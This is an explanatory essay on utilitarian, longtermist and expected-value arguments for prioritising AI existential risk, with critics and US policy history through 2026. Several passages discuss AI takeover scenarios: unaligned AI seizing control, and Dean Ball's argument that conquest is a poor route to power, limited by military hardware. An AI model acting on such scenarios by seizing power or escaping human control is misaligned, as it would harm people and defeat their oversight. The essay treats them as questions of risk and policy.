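# Utilitarian reasoning about AI and the far future, and its critics in AI policy

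## Utilitarianism, expected value and deep uncertainty

Some philosophers and philanthropists hold that reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe matters more than almost any other good a person or government could do, because humanity's future could contain vast numbers of lives. They draw on utilitarianism, a family of moral theories that judge acts by the wellbeing they produce, and on expected value, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. Critics in AI policy object that proponents of this view make confident demands of governments based on guesses about unknowable scenarios.

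Suppose a legislature is considering limits on the open release of AI models, in which developers publish a model's files for anyone to download and alter. A supporter of the limits says that advanced AI has at least a 1% chance of wiping out humanity and that no government should accept that risk. An opponent replies that somebody made up the 1% figure.

Both positions have defenders. Fortune (2025) quoted Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, as saying that extinction is so bad that even a 1% chance of it is "not acceptable". The article tied his remark to a call for independent scrutiny of AI companies' safety methods, which is a much weaker measure than a ban. On the other side, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, pointed out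 that if governments believed the 1% figure, the billions of lives at stake would justify raising spending on the problem by orders of magnitude and perhaps stopping AI development altogether. An estimate with such large consequences needs a method to support it, and they found none.

The dispute resumed in September 2026, when Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) objected that the figure sounds scientific although no data support it. People on both sides tend not to separate how likely a catastrophe is, how sure anyone can be of that estimate, and what a government should do when nobody can be sure.

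### Adding up value

Total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, whoever has it and whenever they live. Imagine two futures in which people are equally happy. In one, ten billion people live in each of the next ten centuries; in the other, humanity dies out after the first. A total utilitarian rates the longer future ten times as good, and so counts extinction as the loss of nine centuries of lives as well as the deaths of the people then alive. Someone who cares only about people who already exist would count only the deaths.

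Expected value deals with not knowing which outcome will come. Multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, then add the products. With a catastrophe of probability *p*, and no catastrophe otherwise, the sum is:

EV = *p* × V(catastrophe) + (1 − *p*) × V(no catastrophe)

If the world's population is 8.3 billion and each death counts as −1, with nothing else counted, a 1% chance of extinction has an expected value of 0.01 × (−8.3 billion) + 0.99 × 0, or −83 million. A law that halved that chance would save 41.5 million lives in expectation, although it would very probably save nobody. If the chance were 0.01% to begin with, the same law would save 415,000 lives in expectation. This hundredfold difference is why the parties to the debate dispute the probability of extinction. A total utilitarian would also count every future life that extinction would prevent, which makes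 the expected loss enormously larger.

The *p* in such a sum is usually a credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. The method isn't specific to utilitarians; insurers do the same sum with money. A person can accept total utilitarianism without expected value, or the reverse, because the first ranks outcomes and the second ranks gambles over outcomes. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021) adopt both as working assumptions and call them controversial. They argue that their conclusion survives relaxing most of these assumptions, except possibly the one about how to treat very small probabilities.

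### Three ideas that do not require utilitarianism

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a worldwide tyranny that nobody can ever overthrow. A parent who cares only about her own children, or a believer who holds human life sacred, has enough reason to fear such a catastrophe without being a utilitarian.

People in AI circles informally call someone's probability that AI causes such a catastrophe their p(doom), but these figures do not all refer to the same event. Hubinger's is for the death of every human within ten years, though Shendruk reports it with an earlier deadline of 2030. *Can AI cause human extinction?* (Basir, 2026) lists an estimate of 10–20% over 30 years from Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, next to one of about 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei's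 estimate is for "extreme negative impacts", which could fall well short of extinction. Comparing such numbers directly makes people's views look more or less similar than they are.

Strong longtermism is the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. Greaves and MacAskill take the far future to begin about a century from now. They distinguish a version of the claim about which options are best from a version about what people ought to do, because they do not assume consequentialism, the view that only an act's consequences make it right or wrong. On their account, a strong longtermist can believe in rights and duties that no calculation overrides. They say that an earlier argument, made by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, started from total utilitarianism. This may be one reason people think strong longtermism requires utilitarianism.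 Longtermism is the weaker claim that we should be particularly concerned that the far future goes well.

Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good with their money or careers. Many work on AI risk, while others pay for malaria nets. William MacAskill, who co-founded the movement, told Yascha Mounk in the interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism* that people confuse it with more controversial ideas such as utilitarianism. He also gave two separate reasons for working on global catastrophes. The first is the benefit to people alive today, which he thinks may rival that of malaria nets, and the second is the loss to all later generations. Only the second depends on a view about the far future, so a critic who refutes longtermism must still answer the first. MacAskill puts the probability of a loss of control over AI that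 causes mass violence or mass harm between 1% and 10%, and at that level the benefit to people alive today is already a substantial reason to work on the risk.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The opponent in the legislature is complaining about what economists have long called "uncertainty". In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for cases in which people know the distribution of outcomes across a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from past statistics. Car insurance is the standard example. An insurer cannot tell which drivers will crash next year but knows roughly how many will. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the estimate might shift by some 20% depending on which past data the insurer uses, which is good enough to set a premium.

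Knight used "uncertainty" for situations so nearly unique that nobody can group them with similar cases. He was concerned with business, where a manufacturer who builds a factory must judge what customers will want by the time the goods are ready and has no records of identical factories to consult.

Knight did not think that unmeasurable dangers lie outside rational calculation, although critics who borrow his distinction sometimes read it that way. He observed that a person facing uncertainty still expresses the judgement as odds and feels about it much as about any other probability. For someone dealing with a single isolated case, he wrote, it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable. The advantage of known odds comes from pooling many cases so that losses and gains cancel out, which is impossible with human extinction.

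The lack of a precedent does not by itself rule out a well-founded probability. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that although nobody has ever seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the frequency of large ones, and can use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would darken the sky and ruin world agriculture. They argue that AI has no comparable record of similar cases and no comparable physics on which to base an estimate.

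Policy analysts use the wider term "deep uncertainty". Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institution RAND, define it as a situation in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following: the model of how the main forces interact, the probabilities to put into it, or the value of the possible outcomes. In their example, climate policy, any serious study must look a century ahead because greenhouse gases stay in the air for decades or centuries and power stations run for decades. Nobody can say how likely it is that some new technology will make emission cuts cheap, and each interested group has an incentive to pick the probabilities that favour the policy it already wants.

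This definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance, so a decision remains deeply uncertain if one party fully trusts a model but the others reject it. It also covers values, which Knight's did not. AI risk meets every part of the definition. Researchers have no agreed model of how an AI system would escape human control, their probabilities differ widely, and they disagree over whether extinction means the loss of eight billion lives or also of all the lives that might have followed. Lempert and colleagues allow analysts to use probabilities in such cases, but ask them to check how much the numbers would have to change to alter the recommendation.

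### High probabilities and well-supported ones

One coin has landed heads in half of its ten thousand throws. Another has never been tossed and may be bent, by an unknown amount and in an unknown direction. A gambler who must bet on a single throw of either coin has no reason to favour heads or tails, so she gives heads a 50% probability in both cases.

If each coin now lands heads ten times in a row, she should stay at about 50% for the well-tested coin. For the other, if she began by treating every degree of bias as equally likely, the probability of heads on the next throw rises to 11 in 12. Her two initial figures of 50% gave the same betting odds, but she had a long record for one coin and almost no evidence about the other. Some philosophers would advise her to hold an imprecise credence about the untested coin, a range of probabilities instead of a single number, because the evidence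 does not determine one.

Knight made much the same distinction: a person may estimate a probability and also recognise that the estimate has only a certain degree of validity. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Hinton did both on television, telling the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, and that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate". These statements are consistent because he was giving a subjective probability for an event with no track record. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind declined to give odds. Basir reports that she called such estimates "just guessing" but insisted that the risk is not zero.

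A probability can be poorly supported without being small. The untested coin is no less likely than the other to land heads, and showing that nobody has good grounds for saying 1% does not show that the chance is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published forecasts are too high, but they accept that nobody can know for sure.

How well an estimate is supported does affect what one should do next. The gambler would pay to toss the untested coin a few times before betting, but would pay nothing to toss the other. Governments with a poorly supported estimate likewise have reason to look for evidence before they commit themselves, if it is safe to wait. With extinction it may not be, because concrete evidence may arrive too late, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, concludes that the danger deserves special attention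 even though experts disagree about its probability, if only to make sure that the probability is minute.

### Five complaints in one

Critics use the complaint that "somebody made up the 1%", or something like it, to make five different objections, and a good answer to one may not answer the others.

1. The probabilities have no basis. A forecaster might defend a number by pointing to similar past events, to a tested theory or to a personal record of good forecasts, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these is available for AI extinction. Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, quotes a related objection from Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute: a scientific claim must be open to disproof.

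2. Huge stakes swamp everything else. If extinction is bad enough, even a minuscule chance of it outweighs every ordinary concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because an infinite reward outweighs any doubt. Decision theorists call the underlying preference fanaticism: choosing a tiny chance of an enough greater good over any certain modest one. Better evidence for the probability would not remove the worry, because a minuscule chance may be perfectly well supported.

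3. Nobody knows which actions help. Philosophers speak of cluelessness when a person cannot say whether an act's total effects, near and far, are better or worse than those of the alternative. Someone could accept Hubinger's 10% in full and have no idea whether a given law would raise or lower it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restrictions on AI development would probably raise the risk. A reader replied beneath their essay that if the forecasts are so unreliable, the authors can hardly be confident of that either.

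4. Adherents are surer than their evidence allows. Here the target is the people who make the argument. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told interviewers that he considers extinction the most likely outcome, as Scripps News reports. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that worried people are likelier to take up AI safety or forecasting in the first place, and that within the safety community a high p(doom) has become a way to show commitment. Even if they are right about that, the risk could still be real.

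5. Governments may not impose policy on such grounds. Narayanan and Kapoor have no quarrel with academics who forecast extinction, or with companies that plan around the forecasts. Their objection concerns the state, which in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. On that principle an official might have sound private reasons to believe in a 1% risk and still have no right to close down open models because of it, unless she could justify the figure to the people who would bear the cost.

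## The utilitarian argument for putting AI risk first

A total utilitarian who wants donors and governments to put AI risk ahead of other causes needs five premises.

1. A life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and an additional good life makes the world better.
2. The future may hold vast numbers of good lives.
3. AI could end that future or ruin it.
4. People can lower the chance of this by acting now.
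5. We should choose whatever has the highest expected value.

Premises 1 and 5 are moral, although premise 5 is also a claim about rational choice. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical. Premise 2 is mostly empirical, but calling a life good requires a view about what makes a life go well. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley divide the argument similarly in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. They first observe that an astronomical number of people could exist, then add the moral claim that an event's importance does not depend on when it happens.

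These premises show at most that reducing AI risk is very valuable. Putting it first also requires comparing it with other uses of the money, such as malaria nets or pandemic defences. Philosophers took nearly twenty years to get from the general idea to such a comparison, and they did not start with AI.

### From lost galaxies to a probability for AI

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by estimating how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. A computer built around one star might perform 10⁴² operations a second, and 10¹⁷ a second should be enough to simulate a human brain. The supercluster could therefore support about 10³⁸ simulated people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it loses roughly 10²⁹ potential lives. For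 readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person, he repeated the calculation with ten billion biological humans around each star and still found a loss of more than 10¹³ lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, although numbers like these may seem to be a reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause would last years or decades. He estimated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. For example, a civilisation that could flourish for a billion years loses 1% of that span if it starts ten million years late, and the same amount in expectation if it faces an extra one-percentage-point risk of never starting. On this reasoning, a utilitarian can replace the goal of maximising expected wellbeing with the simpler goal of minimising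 existential risk. Bostrom thought that people who value friendship or beauty as well as happiness would reach much the same conclusion, provided that they add these goods up across people and don't discount them for coming later.

Like that essay, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) considers danger from any source. Its most cautious estimate of future lives leaves out space settlement and simulated minds. If a billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, the future holds 10¹⁶ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, is then worth 100 million lives. Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

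Neither work identifies which danger to tackle first. That requires probabilities, which the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord estimated in his book *The Precipice* (2020). He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. According to *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023), the figure drew headlines and appeared in an Australian politician's speech. Ord put the risk from "unaligned" AI (roughly, AI that does not share human goals) at about 1 in 10, and the risks from nuclear war and climate change at about 1 in 1,000 each. By his estimates, AI accounts for more than half of the total risk and is about a hundred times as likely to cause such a catastrophe as either of the others.

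Ord asked readers to treat his estimates as orders of magnitude and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, MichaelA found even that margin surprisingly narrow for such a subject. He also could not tell whether the AI estimate covered only systems that seize power for themselves, or also obedient systems that make a catastrophic mistake or serve a tyrant.

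Four years after the book, Ord explained in *The Precipice Revisited* that the scenario he had concentrated on was based on an earlier kind of AI. In the late 2010s the leading systems were agents that learned to beat opponents at games. Language models, which replaced them at the forefront, learn from human writing and are not inherently agents, so the old scenario does not apply to them directly. But he expected people to build powerful agents out of them, and he thought competition among the world's largest companies had become a new source of danger.

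### What $100 buys

Greaves and MacAskill compare reducing AI risk with distributing malaria nets in a single calculation. They use a main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives, a low estimate of 10¹⁸ and a "restricted" estimate of 10¹⁴. The restricted estimate is based on ten billion lives a century on Earth for a million years, with no space settlement and no conscious machines.

They assume a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction over the coming century, well below the 1–10% that they attribute to expert opinion. They estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would reduce that chance by at least 1% in relative terms.

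- 0.1% × 1% = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001. For $1 billion, the risk falls by 0.001 percentage points, or one in 100,000.
- $1 billion is ten million lots of $100. Dividing 0.00001 by ten million gives 10⁻¹², so each $100 cuts the risk by one in a trillion.
- 10⁻¹² × 10¹⁴ = 100 lives on the restricted estimate. The low estimate gives a million lives and the main estimate a trillion.

Someone who reads 0.001% as the fraction 0.001 will get answers a hundred times too large. Greaves and MacAskill's own figures are correct.

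For malaria nets they assume that $4,000 saves a life, which comes to 0.025 lives per $100. They also work out the far-future benefit of preparing for pandemics and of finding the large asteroids that astronomers have not yet detected:

| Use of $100 | Lives, if the future holds 10¹⁴ | Lives, if it holds 10¹⁸ | Lives, if it holds 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
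| Pandemic preparation | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Asteroid detection | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Malaria nets (near-term benefit only) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the restricted estimate, AI safety does 4,000 times as much good as nets, and the other two precautions do less good than nets. AI safety is the only one of the three that does more good than nets on all three estimates of the future's size. It also has the weakest evidence, since Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence to guide estimates of what AI safety work achieves. For asteroids, they can draw on decades of sky surveys with known costs.

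AI's 5,000-fold lead over pandemics comes mostly from an assumption about cost. They assume that an AI catastrophe is about 22 times as likely as an extinction-level pandemic. The remaining factor of 250 comes from their assumption that cutting the danger by 1% costs $1 billion for AI and $250 billion for pandemics. The pandemic figure, which they describe as very conservative, is for strengthening health systems in general. A cheaper programme aimed only at the deadliest pathogens might close much of the gap.

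Greaves and MacAskill also give assumptions under which AI spending would save fewer lives than bed nets. Suppose the future holds 10¹⁴ lives, the chance of an AI catastrophe is only 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that chance. AI spending would then save 0.001 lives per $100, making it 25 times less effective than nets. They consider this combination of assumptions unreasonable but acknowledge that this is contentious, and they list their cost-effectiveness figures among the weakest parts of their case.

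The comparison leaves out the long-run effects of malaria nets. A child who survives may have descendants for thousands of years, and her country may grow richer and more stable. Greaves and MacAskill allow that nets might be the best way to improve the far future, though they think this unlikely. Their figures also describe spending at the level of 2020, when only one major foundation prioritized AI safety and policy, and it spent under $30 million a year on them. They are not sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on such work.

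### Lives that never begin

The first premise joins two claims that many people would separate: that a life in the year 3000 matters as much as a life today, and that the world is worse for every person who never exists. One can believe the first and deny the second. Parents who neglect a child have wronged someone, but a couple who decide against a third child have not, because that child never exists. On what philosophers call a "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On such a view, extinction harms the people who die in it but not those who would have been born later.

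The result changes if only people alive today count. With 8.3 billion of them, cutting the risk by one in a trillion saves 0.0083 lives per $100, a third of what nets save. So on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, which put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, someone who counts only living people should buy the nets. If the chance is 5%, the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that they cite, the same $100 saves about 0.4 lives, 17 times as many as nets. (Both estimates assume that the catastrophe would kill everyone and that $1 billion averts 1% of the risk.) A total utilitarian's ranking is the same at either probability.

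Bostrom came to a similar view of the person-affecting position in 2003. Extinction would have cut an average of perhaps 40 years from each of about six billion lives, a loss he thought broadly comparable with those from poverty, hunger and disease. A person-affecting utilitarian should therefore treat existential risk as very important but not as overriding. But he added that advances in medicine might allow some people alive today to live long enough to enjoy the distant future, and he thought it unwarranted to put the chance below about 1%. Given that chance, Bostrom argued, a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the deaths from ageing that delay would allow against the risk of a catastrophe, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety over speed. Utilitarians who agree on the facts about AI could therefore disagree about whether to slow it down.

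Greaves and MacAskill reply that the future could still be heavily populated after an AI catastrophe. An AI system that took control might settle other planets with a huge workforce of conscious machines. A dictator might use AI to make his regime permanent and rule over vast numbers of people. In both cases a large population exists whatever we do now, but our actions affect how well its members live. That matters under nearly every theory of population ethics, including those in which adding people has no value.

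This reply works if the future is bad but still has conscious inhabitants. But if AI kills everyone and leaves behind machines that feel nothing, no later being exists whose life could have gone better, so a person-affecting view again counts only the people who died. The reply also fits badly with the restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ lives, which gives no weight to conscious machines. On that estimate, a world populated by AI systems contains nobody who could benefit, so the reply has to rely on the case of the dictator and his human subjects.

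Another difficulty is that the better future and the worse one would contain different people. A major policy change alters who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations the two populations have no one in common. No particular person is then better off because of the policy. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Southan (2022), in *Summary of Andreas Mogensen, 'Staking our future'*, explains how the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen applies it to longtermism, including the version that aims to improve future lives instead of adding to their number.

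Greaves and MacAskill reply with the example of climate change. Almost all of the expected damage will fall on people not yet born, and any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If non-identity cancelled our duties to them, governments would have no welfare-based duty to limit warming, which Greaves and MacAskill consider clearly false. The example is persuasive for cases where some people will exist whatever we do, but it gives no reason to think that we owe anyone existence.

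### Discounting later lives

Economists routinely give future benefits less weight than present ones. They have good reasons to do so, since people may be richer later and gain less from extra money, and the benefit may never arrive. A longtermist can accept both reasons because neither depends on the date itself. The argument is seriously weakened only if the same amount of wellbeing counts for less merely because it comes later, which economists call pure time preference.

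At a pure discount rate of 1% a year, a life a century from now counts for 37% of a life today, and a life a thousand years from now for about one part in 21,000. The restricted estimate amounts to 100 million new lives every year for a million years. Discounted at 1%, these lives count as about ten billion (100 million ÷ 0.01), and $100 spent on AI safety buys 0.01 of a life, less than half of what it buys when spent on bed nets. The two are equally effective at a rate of about 0.4%.

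Greaves and MacAskill accept that a zero discount rate is "near-essential" to their argument and that even a modest positive rate would defeat it. Bostrom wrote that his conclusion could survive some discounting. But any constant rate large enough to matter in economics greatly shortens the delay he could justify to reduce existential risk. At a 1% annual rate, delaying the whole future by one year lowers its present value by about 1%, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about one year instead of ten million.

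The usual argument for a zero rate is that a broken leg hurts as much in 2126 as in 2026. Greaves and MacAskill report that moral philosophers almost universally accept a zero rate and that the view is "reasonably widespread" among economists, but only 38% of the specialist academic economists in the survey they cite agreed with it.

A person might instead favour her contemporaries over strangers in the distant future, much as she favours her friends over strangers today. This preference need not grow stronger with each year into the future. If she gave each person alive now a hundred times the weight of each future person, AI safety's advantage over bed nets would fall from 4,000-fold to 40-fold on the restricted estimate. Greaves and MacAskill think plausible forms of partiality would not discount the future enough to overturn their conclusion, and that seems right on their own figures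 for AI.

### Duties to particular people

Parents owe their own children things they do not owe strangers, and most people think some acts are wrong however much good they would do. Greaves and MacAskill allow that a parent may always be permitted to save her own child and that torture may always be forbidden. They argue that one ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal is at stake, no serious moral prohibition stands in the way, and the personal sacrifice is comparatively small. They point to wartime, when people plausibly lose the right to live in luxury or to avoid serious danger.

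A donor who has already decided to give away $100 easily meets these conditions, because giving it to AI safety violates nobody's rights and costs her nothing extra. Greaves and MacAskill deny that the same reasoning would excuse atrocities. They argue that prohibitions on atrocities are absolute or close to it, and that there is almost always another way to achieve a similar long-term benefit. For example, they say France could have become a liberal democracy without the Reign of Terror.

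Some moral philosophers deny that a large enough total benefit creates a duty. They hold that no number of mild headaches could outweigh one person's death, because no one with a headache has as strong a complaint as the person who would die. By that standard, the beneficiaries of AI safety have weak claims. The whole $1 billion improves any one future person's prospects by at most one in 100,000, while a patient who needs an operation stands to lose her life. The philosopher Karri Heikkinen argues that strong longtermism conflicts with such views, and traces the conflict to the principle that high stakes override most other considerations.

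Greaves and MacAskill respond that rejecting such sums would excuse people from too many duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, or a voter in a general election, could expect to make only a tiny difference to any other individual, yet people do have a duty to act in at least some such cases. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up the chance to save many identified people, which may weaken the argument. A health minister who closed a dialysis ward to pay for AI safety research would be giving up that chance.

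A government also has to decide how much to spend in total. Greaves and MacAskill say that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality requires, society is nowhere near it. That supports spending more than at present but doesn't establish how much more. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, conclude that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. They leave open whether a more expansive form, with much larger investments in the far future, is more plausible. An estimate of the good done by the next $100 cannot settle the total, because the best opportunities tend to get funding first and later spending does less good.

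## How the argument reached AI policy and who objected

Private donors acted on the argument long before any government did. In 2009 Ord and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities (Nolan and Forlini, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, 2026). The movement's early causes included malaria prevention and farm-animal welfare. According to Peter Singer, the philosopher whose 1972 essay on famine inspired the founders, some members then took up dangers that could end the human species, such as nuclear war, bioterrorism and AI, and some of those members gave these dangers priority for the sake of future generations (*La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, 2026).

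Effective altruists funded AI companies early. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and now called Coefficient Giving, reportedly gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Donors from the movement also backed Anthropic at its start (ABC Color, 2026, *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*). Effective altruists helped to found both companies because they believed that people who understood the dangers should control the technology. The Economist, in a leader that the Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, judges that they probably sped AI up by adding to the competition. If that is right, people who were sure of the danger still brought it closer, which supports the complaint that nobody knows which actions help.

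The argument next reached Washington. In 2023 POLITICO reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through a fellowship programme, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, which appears to be part of the same reporting, described a "small army" of effective altruists who dominated thinking about AI in the White House, Congress and the think tanks. Some observers called the movement a cult.

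The movement's access to policymakers is easier to show than its influence on them. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a 2025 position paper for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Müller and Spielkamp cite Max Katz, whom an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich then became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy in 2023 and 2024. Müller and Spielkamp say this demonstrates direct channels of influence. But Heinrich had co-founded the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before Katz arrived, which would by itself explain his role. Müller and Spielkamp don't name a decision that Heinrich made differently because of Katz.

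In California, the movement's allies helped write SB 1047, which Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group with Open Philanthropy funding, co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write and follow safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. It would also have made them liable for catastrophes that reasonable care would have prevented. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that rules triggered by a model's size and cost could overlook dangerous smaller models and give the public a false sense of security.

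### What advocates told governments

The philosophers' papers base their case mostly on future generations, who also mattered to many of the donors, but advocates hardly mention them when addressing governments. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, asking that the risk of extinction from AI be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't mention how many people might live later. SB 1047 defined the harms it was meant to prevent as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, by such means as a biological weapon or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. SB 53, a narrower law that California adopted in 2025, uses a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. Neither threshold depends on how many people might live in the future.

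Advocates who are more alarmed about AI have less need to appeal to the far future. *DC vs. Silicon Valley* reported that the most ardent effective altruists in Washington thought the decisive advances were only months or years away. If they were right, the danger to people now alive would be reason enough for a law.

Refuting strong longtermism therefore does not refute the case for SB 1047, but a critic can still object to how the bill reached the agenda. Donors who cared about extinction paid for people to work on bioweapons and runaway systems, and fewer people had funding to draft bills about biased hiring software. Legislators cannot tell from the bill alone which other bills were never drafted.

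Advocates who believe the far-future argument but lead with deaths of people alive today usually believe both arguments, though they may seem to be hiding something. Their opponents also choose which arguments to present in public. Dean Ball, a prominent sceptic of AI regulation, said he publicly defended open models on the grounds of innovation because that argument made sense to people at the time. His deeper motive was a long-term worry that a few AI companies would become too powerful.

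### Dean Ball and the cost of acting early

Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan during five months at the White House in 2025. Later that year he explained his position in an interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism. He defined superintelligence as AI that is robustly better than humans at all mental tasks. He put the chance of it arriving within 20 years at 80% or 90%, and few of the people he disagrees with would go much higher.

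He disagrees with them about what happens next. He thinks it unlikely, though not impossible, that an AI system would turn on humanity, mainly because he considers conquest a poor way to gain power. He argues that wars destroy wealth and that the most successful conquerors of the modern era have been businesses, so an AI system seeking resources would do better to create economic value. He also expects physical limits to slow any takeover. Some American nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s, and he thinks connecting the armed forces' equipment to a common system would take 15 or 20 years, perhaps more.

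The argument from incentives does not cover an AI system that could do all human work and could not lose a fight. Trade works better than conquest among humans partly because each side needs things the other makes and can defend itself if attacked, and such a system would have neither reason to trade. The physical limits Ball describes partly resolve this problem, but only for as long as they last.

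In his own grim scenario, AI systems do nearly all the thinking that people now do for pay, without ever rebelling. A few owners and licensed professionals collect rents, and everyone else lives by doing small services for one another. He compares this with the invention of farming, which, on a disputed reading of the evidence, left people shorter and worse fed than hunter-gatherers.

Ball opposes most regulation because he thinks early rules are hard to undo and could bring about the outcome they were meant to prevent. He admitted, for example, that he did not know whether restrictions on open models would stop a catastrophic misuse or give a few companies permanent control of the technology. He also gave a technical example of how legislators could write a law for the wrong kind of system. Future systems might remember more just by reading longer inputs, in which case today's rules would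 be roughly adequate, or they might continually rewrite themselves as they learn, which would create different risks.

He makes exceptions where the danger is well defined. Mathematicians have good reason to believe that quantum computers could break today's encryption, so governments are right to set standards for new codes now. He puts defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks and engineered diseases in the same category.

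Ball had recently said that he might let guesses about the future guide his personal decisions, but would want more confidence before basing policy recommendations on them. Wiblin challenged this, asking whether he held back because acting on a mistaken guess would lower expected value or because he did not want to force his views on others. Ball said it was both. He added that he would bet on his picture of the future in financial markets, but that 60% or 70% confidence was not enough for policies that affect many people.

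Simple arithmetic shows when his caution pays. Suppose a law prevents harm of size *B* if the forecast behind it is right, and does harm of size *H* if the forecast is wrong. If *c* is the lawmaker's confidence in the forecast, the law does more good than harm in expectation when:

*c* × *B* > (1 − *c*) × *H*, or *c* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

If a mistaken law does twice as much harm as a correct one prevents, the lawmaker needs to be more than two-thirds sure the law is correct, which is about how sure Ball says he is. If the law might prevent a disaster 99 times as bad as the harm it risks, the lawmaker needs to be only more than 1% sure. Ball and the supporters of early rules could therefore accept the same formula and reach opposite conclusions, because they disagree about how much lasting damage a premature law does. Ball's estimate of that damage is also a forecast. Wiblin pointed out that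 waiting is dangerous too, since a government that acts only when the risk is visible may not have time to build the institutions it needs. Early rules also let officials learn from their mistakes.

Ball revised his view as evidence came in. He wrote against SB 1047 the day after its text appeared, and still moderately opposed it after late amendments. He objected to its liability rules and to its threshold based on the computing power used in training, and he was less sure than its supporters about the exact nature of the catastrophic risks. Within about a month of those amendments, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that had learned to reason at length before answering, and he concluded that capabilities would rise quickly. He supported SB 53 the next year.

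By September 2026 he had joined OpenAI and his position had moved much further. Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) quotes him as writing that human experts could no longer, or soon would no longer, give robust guarantees that the most advanced systems would not act dangerously and unpredictably. He called for an end to the "race" between countries. In a lecture at Harvard that October, he discussed confining information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry, according to a hostile account in The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*. He still preferred agreements and incentives to direct regulation. The change is consistent with his statement in 2025 that he would act when he knew more, but it took only about a year, which supports Wiblin's worry about acting too late.

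### Critics who start from present harms

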